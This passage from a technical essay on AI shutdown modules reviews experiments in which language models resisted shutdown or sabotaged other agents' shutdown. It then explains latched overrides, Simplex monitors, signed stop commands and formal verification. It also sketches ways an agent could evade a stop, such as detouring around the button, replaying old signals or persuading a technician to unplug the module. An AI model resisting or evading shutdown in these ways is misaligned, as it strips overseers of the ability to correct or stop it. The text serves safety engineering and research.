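Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found far higher rates in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

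Clearer instructions greatly reduced these rates, though unevenly. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

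*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues also found that models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over anything a user types. This is awkward for developers, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule about shutdown.

Thorstad thinks the experiment gives little support to fears of catastrophe. It was one study of one task, the models could do no serious harm by continuing, and once the instructions were clear the problem lay mostly with Grok 4. He also cites a reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. In that reply, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) asked whether the models wanted to survive or just didn't know which instruction came first. Their post, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*,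 describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
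| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7% in the first row does not mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs as Schlatter and colleagues define resistance. A model that looked around first and then complied would pass Schlatter and colleagues' test but fail this one. Some failures were misunderstandings. Gemini occasionally issued no command because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, so the third condition includes directions.

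They also examined the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction to comply, this reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the instruction, fewer runs were non-compliant, but the possibility came up in 89% of those non-compliant runs. They compared Gemini's position to that of an escape room player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the game.

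Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain most of the effect, and that this experiment is a poor way to detect any wish to survive. The last row of the table supports them, because a model that valued its own survival should also have resisted after finishing the task. Their disagreement with Schlatter and colleagues is fairly narrow, since the title of the earlier paper already attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. The two groups differ on how completely clearer wording removes the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the other group's clarified instructions in their own setup and found them less effective than their own instructions.

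They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. A slightly different task or more runs might bring the resistance back. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A reader of their post objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong word. The reader argued that the model sees that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which is the reasoning that worries people. It complies only because an explicit instruction currently counts for more. If so, developers would need a new instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. The post's side replied that a model whose goals come from its instructions is much safer than one with lasting goals of its own, because people can write the instructions so that shutdown always comes first.

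Both accounts fit the results, and a designer of a last-resort module doesn't have to choose between them. In either case, whether the model stops depends on a few sentences of instructions. Those sentences are part of its specification, and a developer could easily forget them or phrase them badly. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's table suggests how serious such a mistake might be.

### When one agent interferes with another's shutdown

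An agent may also interfere with another agent's shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for this behavior. The newspaper Financial Express reports that agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

According to the German trade publication etailment, in *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers gave the agents no task that a shutdown would interrupt and only asked them to explore their surroundings. Unfinished work therefore does not easily explain why the agents interfered with shutdown. They interfered more often when the shutdown seemed more permanent and when more agents were present, and less often when the agent due for shutdown was unfamiliar or when the surroundings presented shutdown as routine. An explicit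 ban reduced the interference but did not eliminate it.

Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the behavior. Since working agents usually have something to do, 38.3% is probably a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the rate rose again when the task triggered the shutdown. This matters because a company might well give one agent the job of supervising others and switching them off. As etailment points out, the off switch becomes less dependable when people delegate it to such an agent. A shutdown module should therefore not need the cooperation of any other agent.

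### How often an override would be needed

All these experiments measure how agents behave when they have a choice, which gives a designer some idea of how often an operator would need an override. If an operator sent 1,000 signed requests under the conditions of the Terminal-Bench tests, divided equally among the seven models, about 97 would fail to produce a registered stop. About three would fail if she sent them all to GPT-5.6-Sol. These figures don't predict failure rates in real work because, as Perez notes, the tests are stylised and nobody has measured how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use.

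The rates cannot show whether an override would work, because ShutdownMod ends with the model's reply and has no mechanism for stopping a model that refuses.

A low refusal rate is not a good reason to leave out the shutdown module. Biyani and colleagues tested models whose goals came from their assigned task, and they point out that a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. Their method would also give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request. Developers can try to make refusals rarer, for instance by training agents to have no preference for running longer, but an error in training could undo this.

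The results on signatures matter for the design of a shutdown module, because a module also has to distinguish an operator's command from a forgery. In ShutdownMod, the controller checks the signature, but the model decides whether to request the check and how to act on the result. A module would have to check the signature itself and then stop the agent without relying on its cooperation.

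## How the module overrides the agent

A shutdown module that does not rely on the agent's cooperation has to sit between the agent and whatever the agent acts with. In the warehouse robot, it sits between the planning software and the motors and runs a short loop many times a second:

```
mode = RUNNING

repeat every 10 milliseconds:
    proposed = latest output from the agent

    if a valid shutdown command has arrived:
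        mode = STOPPED
    else if mode is STOPPED and a valid reset has arrived:
        mode = READY
    else if mode is READY and a valid start command has arrived:
        mode = RUNNING

    if mode is RUNNING:
        send proposed to the motors
    else:
        send the stopping action to the motors
```

In RUNNING mode the agent controls the robot, and the module only passes the agent's outputs to the motors. After a valid command, the module discards those outputs and sends its own stopping action, even if the agent keeps proposing to crush parcels. The loop takes the agent's latest output and never waits for a new one, so an agent can't prevent a stop by never responding.

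The module then stays in STOPPED mode until a person resets it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call such a system *latched* in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). An unlatched system returns control to the agent as soon as the machine is safe again. That suits a brief danger such as an obstacle, but stopping the robot doesn't correct a wrong reward function.

Emergency-stop buttons on factory machines are latched too. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850) requires that a single human action can trigger the stop, that the stop overrides the machine's other functions, and that it holds until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine, which is why the loop has a READY mode.

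### What the override is worth in Carey's game

In Carey's second game, the human can expect −1.05 at best, because a faulty agent ignores her order to shut down. Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down whenever she orders it, and changes nothing else. The agent knows it is hard-coded this way, and its reward function is still wrong in 10% of cases.

In Carey's strategy, the human orders the safe action, then orders the agent to shut down if it takes the risky one anyway. With probability 0.9 the agent is correct and obeys the first order, for a payoff of 1; otherwise it is faulty and takes the risky action, and the human stops it, for a payoff of 0. The human's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

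She can do better by using what she knows about θ, the number that describes what she wants. When θ is 0, the risky action is worth 2 points to her, so she can order it and let even a faulty agent carry on. When θ is 1, she follows Carey's strategy. Her expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45. The improvement from −1.05 comes entirely from the 5% of cases in which she used to lose 50 points and now loses nothing.

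The faulty agent still enters the button state, where she can stop it, because under its reward function no sensible human would want to.

### Why the gate should act on raw outputs

In Carey's model, the override replaces the agent's choice with the shutdown action. In a real machine, software has to turn "the shutdown action" into voltages, and that software should not be the agent's. If the module selects "stop" but leaves the agent's software to perform it, the robot that confuses "stop" with "slow down" will slow down and keep rolling, while the log records a successful stop.

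The module avoids this error by working on raw outputs, such as the voltages that drive the motors, so its stopping action has the same effect whatever the agent calls it. For a language model that acts by issuing commands, the equivalent place for the gate is the software that runs them. The gate there blocks the next command even if the model claims to have stopped.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this kind of separation into a small wheeled rover steered by a neural network, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to run the network in one virtual machine and trusted safety software in another. Only the safety software could control the motors. The network wrote its proposed speed to a buffer, and the safety software read it and determined what command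 to send to the motors.

The gate stops only what passes through it, and in the rover, the network's virtual machine also had its own internet connection. Blocking its motor commands would not have stopped it from sending messages. That connection hardly matters for a network that only steers, but many AI agents do most of their work over one. The hypervisor can also be configured to shut down a whole virtual machine and restore a trusted backup, which would cut off the connection.

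### Getting a genuine command to the module

The shutdown command needs a channel that bypasses the agent, because the agent could otherwise delay or drop the command. The simplest channel is a wire from a button on the robot. Anyone who can reach the button can press it, and a password would only slow them down.

A radio command needs authentication, because anyone with a transmitter could send one. A standard solution is for the operator's device to sign each command with a private key and for the module to check the signature with the matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so an agent that read the module's memory still couldn't forge a command. The signed message should also contain a number that increases each time, such as "stop, robot 7, message 42". If the module accepts only numbers higher than the last one it received, nobody can reuse a recording of a genuine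 command.

Securing such a link on a small machine is feasible. Pike (2016) describes a drone autopilot whose builders encrypted its wireless link to the base station, among many other precautions. A team of experienced attackers with full access to the system, including its source code, mostly failed to find vulnerabilities.

Authentication can also block a genuine command, for instance if the operator has lost the key. A forged stop usually wastes some working time, but refusing a real one could kill someone, so it makes sense to let the button on the robot work without a signature. Resets need the strictest check, because a forged one brings an agent that somebody stopped for a reason one step closer to running again, and the agent itself may have a motive to forge it.

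### Choosing the stopping action

Engineers sort stops into three categories. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the definitions in the second column below. They come from an American standard for industrial machinery, and the international standard IEC 60204-1 uses the same categories.

| Category | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The machine may coast, or drop what it is holding |
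| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The motors and their controls must work a little longer |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | The machine can start moving again |

According to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, a machine's emergency stop can be category 0 or 1, but not category 2. In a category 1 stop, an industrial robot controller described in ABB's *Product manual* uses the robot's motors to brake, then cuts the power after about one second.

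A shutdown module could use that second as a deadline, braking first and then cutting the power whether or not the braking had worked. It would have to control the brakes itself, or the stop would depend on the agent again. If the robot is holding a pallet above someone, cutting the power is safe only if the lift has a brake that clamps shut without power. A stopped machine can still be dangerous if it has pinned someone against a wall. An earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), therefore says that the stop must not impair any means of freeing trapped people.

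Some machines can't stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft should instead fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft should move into a safe orbit. Circling is only a temporary measure, because the aircraft will run out of fuel.

A stop can also come too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the warehouse robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, and 4.5 metres from a speed of 3. If the robot is 2 metres from a person and moving at 3 metres per second when the command arrives, even a flawless module can't stop it in time. A stop can be safe at any moment only if something restricts the agent before anyone gives the command.

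### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* imposes this kind of restriction. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the machine, a simple, trusted controller serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that might contain errors and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person does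 the fast program's job.

A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The Simplex monitor instead predicts the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command, even though it may be wrong. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a backup based on the older, simpler control rules of the Boeing 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the limits the backup can handle.

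Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar system saving a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed three orders to recover and got no response. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor couldn't help because he could only tell the pilot what to do, and the pilot was unconscious.

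Auto GCAS acted without an order, so a monitor of this kind could protect people when no supervisor is awake. But it can react only to dangers its designers have defined. A collision monitor would not stop a robot that crushes parcels at a steady, moderate speed and never hits a wall. The shutdown command needs no definition of danger, because a person decides when to use it. The warehouse robot should therefore have both a monitor that keeps it slow enough to stop and a shutdown command for dangers the designers did not foresee.

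The monitor limits the agent's freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that Simplex confines the complex controller to the region from which engineers have certified that the simple one can recover. If they certify a smaller region than necessary, they restrict the complex controller without making the system safer. A more capable backup might recover from more situations, but such backups are hard to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof.

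False alarms can make people abandon a safety system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. They also gave pilots an off switch, which increased pilots' trust in the system. A shutdown module must not give the agent such a switch, because the agent, like the pilot, is the one being overridden and could use it to prevent the override.

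### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues tested their rover in the corridors of their laboratory. As the rover approached an obstacle, the trusted software limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. A human operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle.

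They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The trusted software reduced the speed whenever the rover came too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course. This was an easy test, as the researchers more or less admit, because the attacker could only multiply a number and did not try to reach the trusted software.

The protection had drawbacks. Because the corridor was only about two metres wide, Nesti and colleagues made the safety zones at the sides smaller than they otherwise would have, to avoid many needless stops. They also tried the architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. Sending data to the network and getting an answer then took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available in each cycle.

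*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. TheRL-based version in the paper can return control to a neural network and retrain it after a dangerous output. This is useful for a network that makes occasional mistakes, but it would be a poor choice for a last resort. The software would decide whether to give the agent control again, and a person may have stopped the agent for a reason the software can't detect.

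*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The safety mechanism determines whether the controller's proposed actions affect the physical system.

### Stopping when a signal is lost

The loop at the start of this section does nothing if the command never arrives, for example because someone has cut the cable or jammed the radio, or because the operator has collapsed. The designer can guard against this by having the module expect a signed "continue" signal every second and stop the robot when the signals cease. A train's dead-man's handle works similarly, braking the train if the driver lets go.

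Safety engineers already use missing signals to detect broken parts. Hobbs and colleagues recommend watching for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that components send to show they are working. In the pendulum experiment, the monitor also checked that the neural network's messages were recent.

A module that stops the robot when signals go missing will sometimes stop it by accident. Suppose a signal is sent every second and the radio loses one in a thousand, at random. If the module stops the robot after one missing signal, the robot will stop about 86 times a day. If the module waits for three missing signals in a row, this will happen about once in 32 years, but the robot can run for three seconds after the signals cease. At 3 metres per second, it covers 9 metres. Real radio failures also tend to come in bursts, for example when the robot drives behind a steel rack, so a module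 that waits for three missing signals will cause accidental stops more often than once in 32 years.

The designer must also decide who sends the signals. If a program sends them automatically, they show only that the program is running. If a supervisor has to press a key every minute, the signals show that she is awake, but she will sometimes forget to press it. The signals need the same protection against copying as the shutdown command, and arguably more, because an agent trying to keep running has a reason to replay old ones.

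Stopping on a lost signal is right only if stopping is safer than carrying on. Auto GCAS instead leaves the pilot in control if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a broken navigation sensor it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. For the same reason, an AI system that runs a city's electricity grid should not shut down whenever a cable fails. It would need a safe state that keeps the power on, such as control by a simpler program.

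### When the agent avoids the button

Carey's next game adds a route around the button state. The agent is still hard-coded to obey a shutdown order, but on the new route it reaches the rewards without passing through a state where the human can give that order.

The faulty agent takes this route. It expects 2 or 54 points from carrying on, an average of 28, and thinks that a human would order a shutdown only by mistake. In Carey's model, the human makes a mistake less than 1% of the time and then picks an order at random. If there are three possible orders, the agent puts the chance of a mistaken shutdown below 1 in 300. It therefore expects to lose at most about 0.09 points on average by going through the button state, which is enough to make it prefer a detour that loses no points.

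When θ is 1, the human loses 50 points from the detour, which again lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. No outcome in the game gives her more than 2 points, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the total is negative. The override still works perfectly, but the agent never enters the state in which she could use it.

This seems to conflict with the guarantees behind Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues say that a properly assured system stays safe whatever the main controller does, which ought to include trying to escape. But the guarantee assumes that the controller can affect the machine only through the gate, and that the engineers' model of the machine is accurate. Sha likewise says engineers must verify, among other things, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. These assumptions are reasonable for a network that outputs two speeds, but much harder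 to defend for an agent that can talk to people, order parts and write software, since it could persuade a technician to unplug the module.

Designers can block some of the ways an agent might avoid shutdown. Suppose the warehouse robot learns that radio commands don't reach the far corner of the building and starts taking its parcels there. A module that requires a "continue" signal would stop the robot as soon as it lost contact. But the faulty robot would still gain by avoiding the stop, so it might carry a radio relay into the corner and replay old signals, or wait until the supervisor trusted it enough to stop watching. Each defence blocks a method that somebody has thought of, but the agent will still have a reason to look for others unless the designers can remove its incentive to avoid shutdown.

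## What can be verified about a small module

The module's loop fits on half a page, which makes it a good candidate for verification, the mathematical proof that Carey hoped for. A proof covers every case, including agent outputs that no tester would think of, whereas a test shows only that the module stopped the robot in the cases tested. However, the proof applies only to the parts of the machine that it describes.

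Suppose the loop runs as an ordinary program under the Linux operating system. Its `mode` variable is in memory, and Linux keeps other programs from changing it. An agent that takes control of Linux can set `mode` back to RUNNING, and the loop will pass the agent's outputs to the motors even though it still has no bugs. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws through which a program could gain privileges it should not have. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, and a proof that the robot stops would have to cover every line that could affect the module.

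The designer can avoid this by giving the module its own chip or running it on a much smaller operating system. The proof must still cover the loop, the code that checks signatures, the software that operates the radio and the motors, and whatever keeps the agent away from them. Keeping all this small matters because, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification (the description of what the program should do), so doubling the description roughly quadruples the work.

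Small size alone doesn't make code correct. Caliptra is a *root of trust*, the part of a chip that checks that the rest runs only approved software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a language model reviewing Caliptra's code found a flaw that could let Caliptra run unverified software after an update.

### Stating the requirement

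A first version of the requirement might be that, after a valid command at time *t*, the system outputs nothing except the stopping action from time *t* + *k* onward. The delay *k* has to be a specific number. If the loop starts a new pass every 10 milliseconds and each pass takes at most 2 milliseconds, a command that just misses one pass takes effect by the end of the next, so *k* can be 12 milliseconds.

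The module from the previous section fails this requirement, because it lets the robot run again after a reset and a start command. The requirement is too strict and needs an exception:

> If a valid command arrives at time *t*, then the output at every time from *t* + *k* onward is the stopping action, unless a valid reset and then a valid start command have arrived since *t*.

"Valid" needs a definition too, such as "signed with the operator's key and carrying a higher number than any earlier message". Otherwise a module that rejected every command would satisfy the requirement, since it would never receive a valid one. A module that never let the robot move would also satisfy it, so the designer needs to require as well that the module pass on the agent's outputs unchanged while it is in RUNNING mode.

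She also has to define "output". If it means only the voltages on the motor wires, a robot that stands still while sending instructions to the conveyor belts meets the requirement. The requirement doesn't cover the belts, so a proof that the robot meets it would not reveal the omission.

### Two ways to prove it

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a system can reach. The loop has three modes, and on each pass a stop command, a reset and a start command may each be present or absent, which gives 3 × 8 = 24 cases. In the 12 cases with a stop command, the next mode is STOPPED. In the other 12, only a reset moves the loop out of STOPPED, into READY, and only a start command moves it from READY to RUNNING. The loop sends the agent's output to the motors only in RUNNING mode, so the requirement holds if each pass finishes on time.

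If a programmer had put the check for a start command first, the model checker would find a run that breaks the requirement, one that a tester might never try. In that run, the module is in READY mode, a stop and a start command arrive during the same pass, and the robot drives off.

None of the 24 cases mentions what the agent proposes. The proof therefore holds whatever the agent proposes, and the designer doesn't need to understand the agent or trust its reward function. The proof in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) likewise covers any program running on the operating system, whether benign, faulty or malicious.

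Listing cases becomes impractical when the state includes large numbers. For example, a 64-bit message counter has about 18 billion billion values. A designer can sometimes replace the counter with a simpler description, such as "new" or "old", or she can use a *theorem prover*, a program that helps a person write a proof and checks each step.

The proof would rely on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass of the loop. Here it could be "if the module has processed a valid stop command and no valid reset since, the mode is STOPPED." This is true when the module is first switched on, because it has not processed a command yet. If it is true before a pass, the rules of the loop make it true afterwards, whatever the counter's value, so it stays true for any number of passes. Finding such statements is most of the work of verifying a large program. Klein and colleagues estimated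 that about 80% of the properties they proved concerned the preservation of invariants.

Both methods have so far dealt with a description of the loop. Somebody must also prove that the program on the chip behaves as described.

### What it took to verify seL4

The best measured example is seL4, a small operating-system *kernel*, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. Because of that access, a mistake in the kernel can undermine everything else. The 2009 version had 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

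Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do, a more detailed description that a computer could run, and the C program. They proved that the detailed description conforms to the abstract one and that the C program conforms to the detailed one. Any property they could prove about the abstract description in the standard logic for programs therefore held for the C code too.

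The proof and its supporting material came to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. The work took around 20 person-years, 11 for the proof of seL4 itself and 9 for reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of design and programming. By Heiser's rule, a module with a description a tenth as long as seL4's would need about a hundredth of the original 11 person-years, or roughly six weeks. This crude estimate suggests that proving a small module correct is a manageable engineering job, especially if the module runs on a kernel that others have already verified.

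Before verification began in earnest, use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in its C program. Verification revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the description. On the Arm processor used, for example, the value 0xFF means that no device is signalling for attention, but one line of the program checked for a different value. A shutdown module with that kind of mistake might treat "no command" as a command, or the reverse.

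seL4 has grown since. Heiser puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proofs at well over a million. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a violation of the description in verified code since the team completed the first proof in 2009. This is a strong record, though the organisation that looks after seL4 is reporting on its own product.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

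Developers have found defects in every kind of seL4 code that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the gaps, and most of them matter for a shutdown module. The right-hand column below applies the main ones to the warehouse robot.

| The proofs assume that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct | The kernel might corrupt the module's data when switching between programs |
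| The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it | A stray particle could change `mode` from STOPPED to RUNNING |
| The kernel manages the processor's temporary copies of memory correctly | The module might read an old value and miss a command |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | The agent might start with access to the module's memory |
| No other device writes to memory where it shouldn't | A network card or graphics processor could overwrite the kernel |

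The last row matters for any machine that runs a neural network, because the network often runs on a graphics processor that can write directly to memory. Hardware can restrict which parts of memory a device can reach, but only if the designer configures it correctly.

The original proof also assumed that the *compiler*, the program that translates C for the processor, worked correctly. Some processors no longer require this assumption, because an automatic tool proves that the translated program matches the C code.

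The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential also does not cover what a program might learn by timing the kernel. This matters little for the module described earlier, because it holds only a public key.

Mistakes do turn up in these gaps. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash on older Arm processors in the code that manages temporary copies of memory. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next version followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported some of the problems. A crashed kernel can't run the module's loop, so the designer should add a separate timer circuit that cuts the power, or triggers another safe stop, if the module fails to send it a regular signal.

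The 12-millisecond limit needs separate evidence, because a proof that a program computes the right answer does not show how long it takes. Heiser reports an analysis of the longest time seL4 can take on certain processors with an open RISC-V design. A version of seL4 can also reserve processor time for urgent tasks, so that other programs can't use up the time the module needs. The Foundation says engineers have now proved this version correct on RISC-V, while the work for Arm continues. According to Heiser, as of March 2026 seL4's proofs applied only when it ran on a single processor core, which is another reason to give the module its own simple chip.

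### Letting AI systems write the proofs

Proofs are getting easier to produce because language models can now write them. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build a platform on which Anthropic's model Claude produced a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an article from the news outlet РБК-Украина, describes work closer to verifying a shutdown module, in which Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries would not crash under stated conditions.

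Even if an AI system writes the proof that its own off switch works, a separate program can check every step, and that program can be small enough for people to inspect. A correct checker will reject any false step. But a dishonest system could propose a requirement that omits the conveyor belts, and then validly prove that the switch meets it. People therefore need to write the requirement themselves, or at least read it closely, which is another reason to keep it short.

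### Verified monitors

Verifying a monitor that limits the robot's speed requires a proof about the robot's motion as well as the monitor's code. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. The agent asks to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor checks its requests every tenth of a second. By the next check, the robot would have covered 0.205 metres and reached 2.1 metres per second. At that speed, it would need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore accept the request only if the robot has at least 2.41 metres of clear space.

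*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a runtime monitor automatically from a proof. The engineer describes the machine's motion in equations and proves that every permitted action keeps it safe. The method turns the conditions of that proof into checks that run on the machine. Some checks test whether the proof covers the controller's choice. Others compare the machine's measured motion with the equations.

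The second kind of check matters because the equations can be wrong for a particular floor. If oil halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 4 metres instead of 2 to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. The monitor can detect that the robot is slowing less than it should and trigger an emergency response, but it can't provide the extra 2 metres of stopping room. An engineer who expects oil should put the weaker braking into the equations from the start and accept a slower robot.

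The program that carries out the checks can also contain errors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, a chain of tools that turns a machine description already proved safe into a program for the machine's processor, with proofs that each translation preserves safety. These proofs cover the step from the exact numbers in the equations to the rounded numbers that computers use. They tested the program on a small ground robot. As in the Simplex architecture, the verified program replaces any of the untrusted controller's actions that fail its checks. The proofs mainly leave open whether the physical world behaves as described, and the program checks this as it runs.

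### Why not verify the agent itself?

If engineers could prove that the agent would never do anything harmful, they would have less need for a module. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved particular properties of neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden units. They also showed that proving such properties is *NP-complete* in general, which means that the running time of every known method can increase enormously as networks grow. Later tools handle larger networks, but the networks behind leading language models have many billions of parameters.

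Faster verification tools would not solve the harder problem of specifying what to verify. An engineer can state that an aircraft approaching from the left should produce a warning to turn right, but nobody knows how to write a formula that distinguishes every harmful sequence of computer commands from every harmless one. The shutdown module is easier to specify because its formula only has to define what the motors receive after a shutdown command.

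*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility, for instance by disabling its off switch. Better tools can't remove this limit, which applies when an attacker may have altered the agent in any way.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. An agent could behave perfectly while running some program P in the background, then disable its off switch if P ever finishes. This agent is safe only if P never finishes, so a perfect safety checker could determine whether any program finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no program can be a perfect safety checker. The paper adds that this limit also applies to existing proposals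 for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

The result applies to a checker that must work for every agent, so proofs about particular agents may still be possible. Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the seL4 operating system kernel finishes, even though no program can decide such questions in general. They could prove this because they designed seL4 with a proof in mind. Nobody designs large neural networks that way, and an attacker who alters an agent won't design the changes that way either.

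A checker could in principle determine whether an agent will disable its switch within a fixed number of steps by following every possible run to that point. But if it clears the warehouse robot for a million steps of 10 milliseconds each, that covers less than three hours, and the robot might still disable its switch later.

The paper also claims that a randomised checker can settle the limited question efficiently, which seems too strong if taken literally. An agent could pick 100 random bits and misbehave only if they all came up zero. It would not be perfectly safe, but no practical number of trial runs would reveal that. A checker that samples runs can still usefully show that a violation is unlikely within the chosen number of steps.

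The shutdown module avoids the problem because its proof doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behavior. The 24 cases establish what the module does if it receives a command, even though it may be undecidable whether the agent would ever misbehave.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees that reach much further. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with three things:

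- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Omohundro, whose argument about self-preserving chess robots appeared earlier, co-wrote the paper. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of serious harm stays below a stated limit. A verified module fits the same pattern on a small scale, with a world model that describes little more than a chip and its wires.

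Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that the most worrying dangers involve things nobody can model accurately. To prove that an AI system won't help cause a pandemic, one would need to predict what a new molecule does in human bodies and how people respond. Even a good model would need measurements of the world that nobody can make. The engineers behind seL4, who have spent far more time than most people proving things about real-world software, agree that proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

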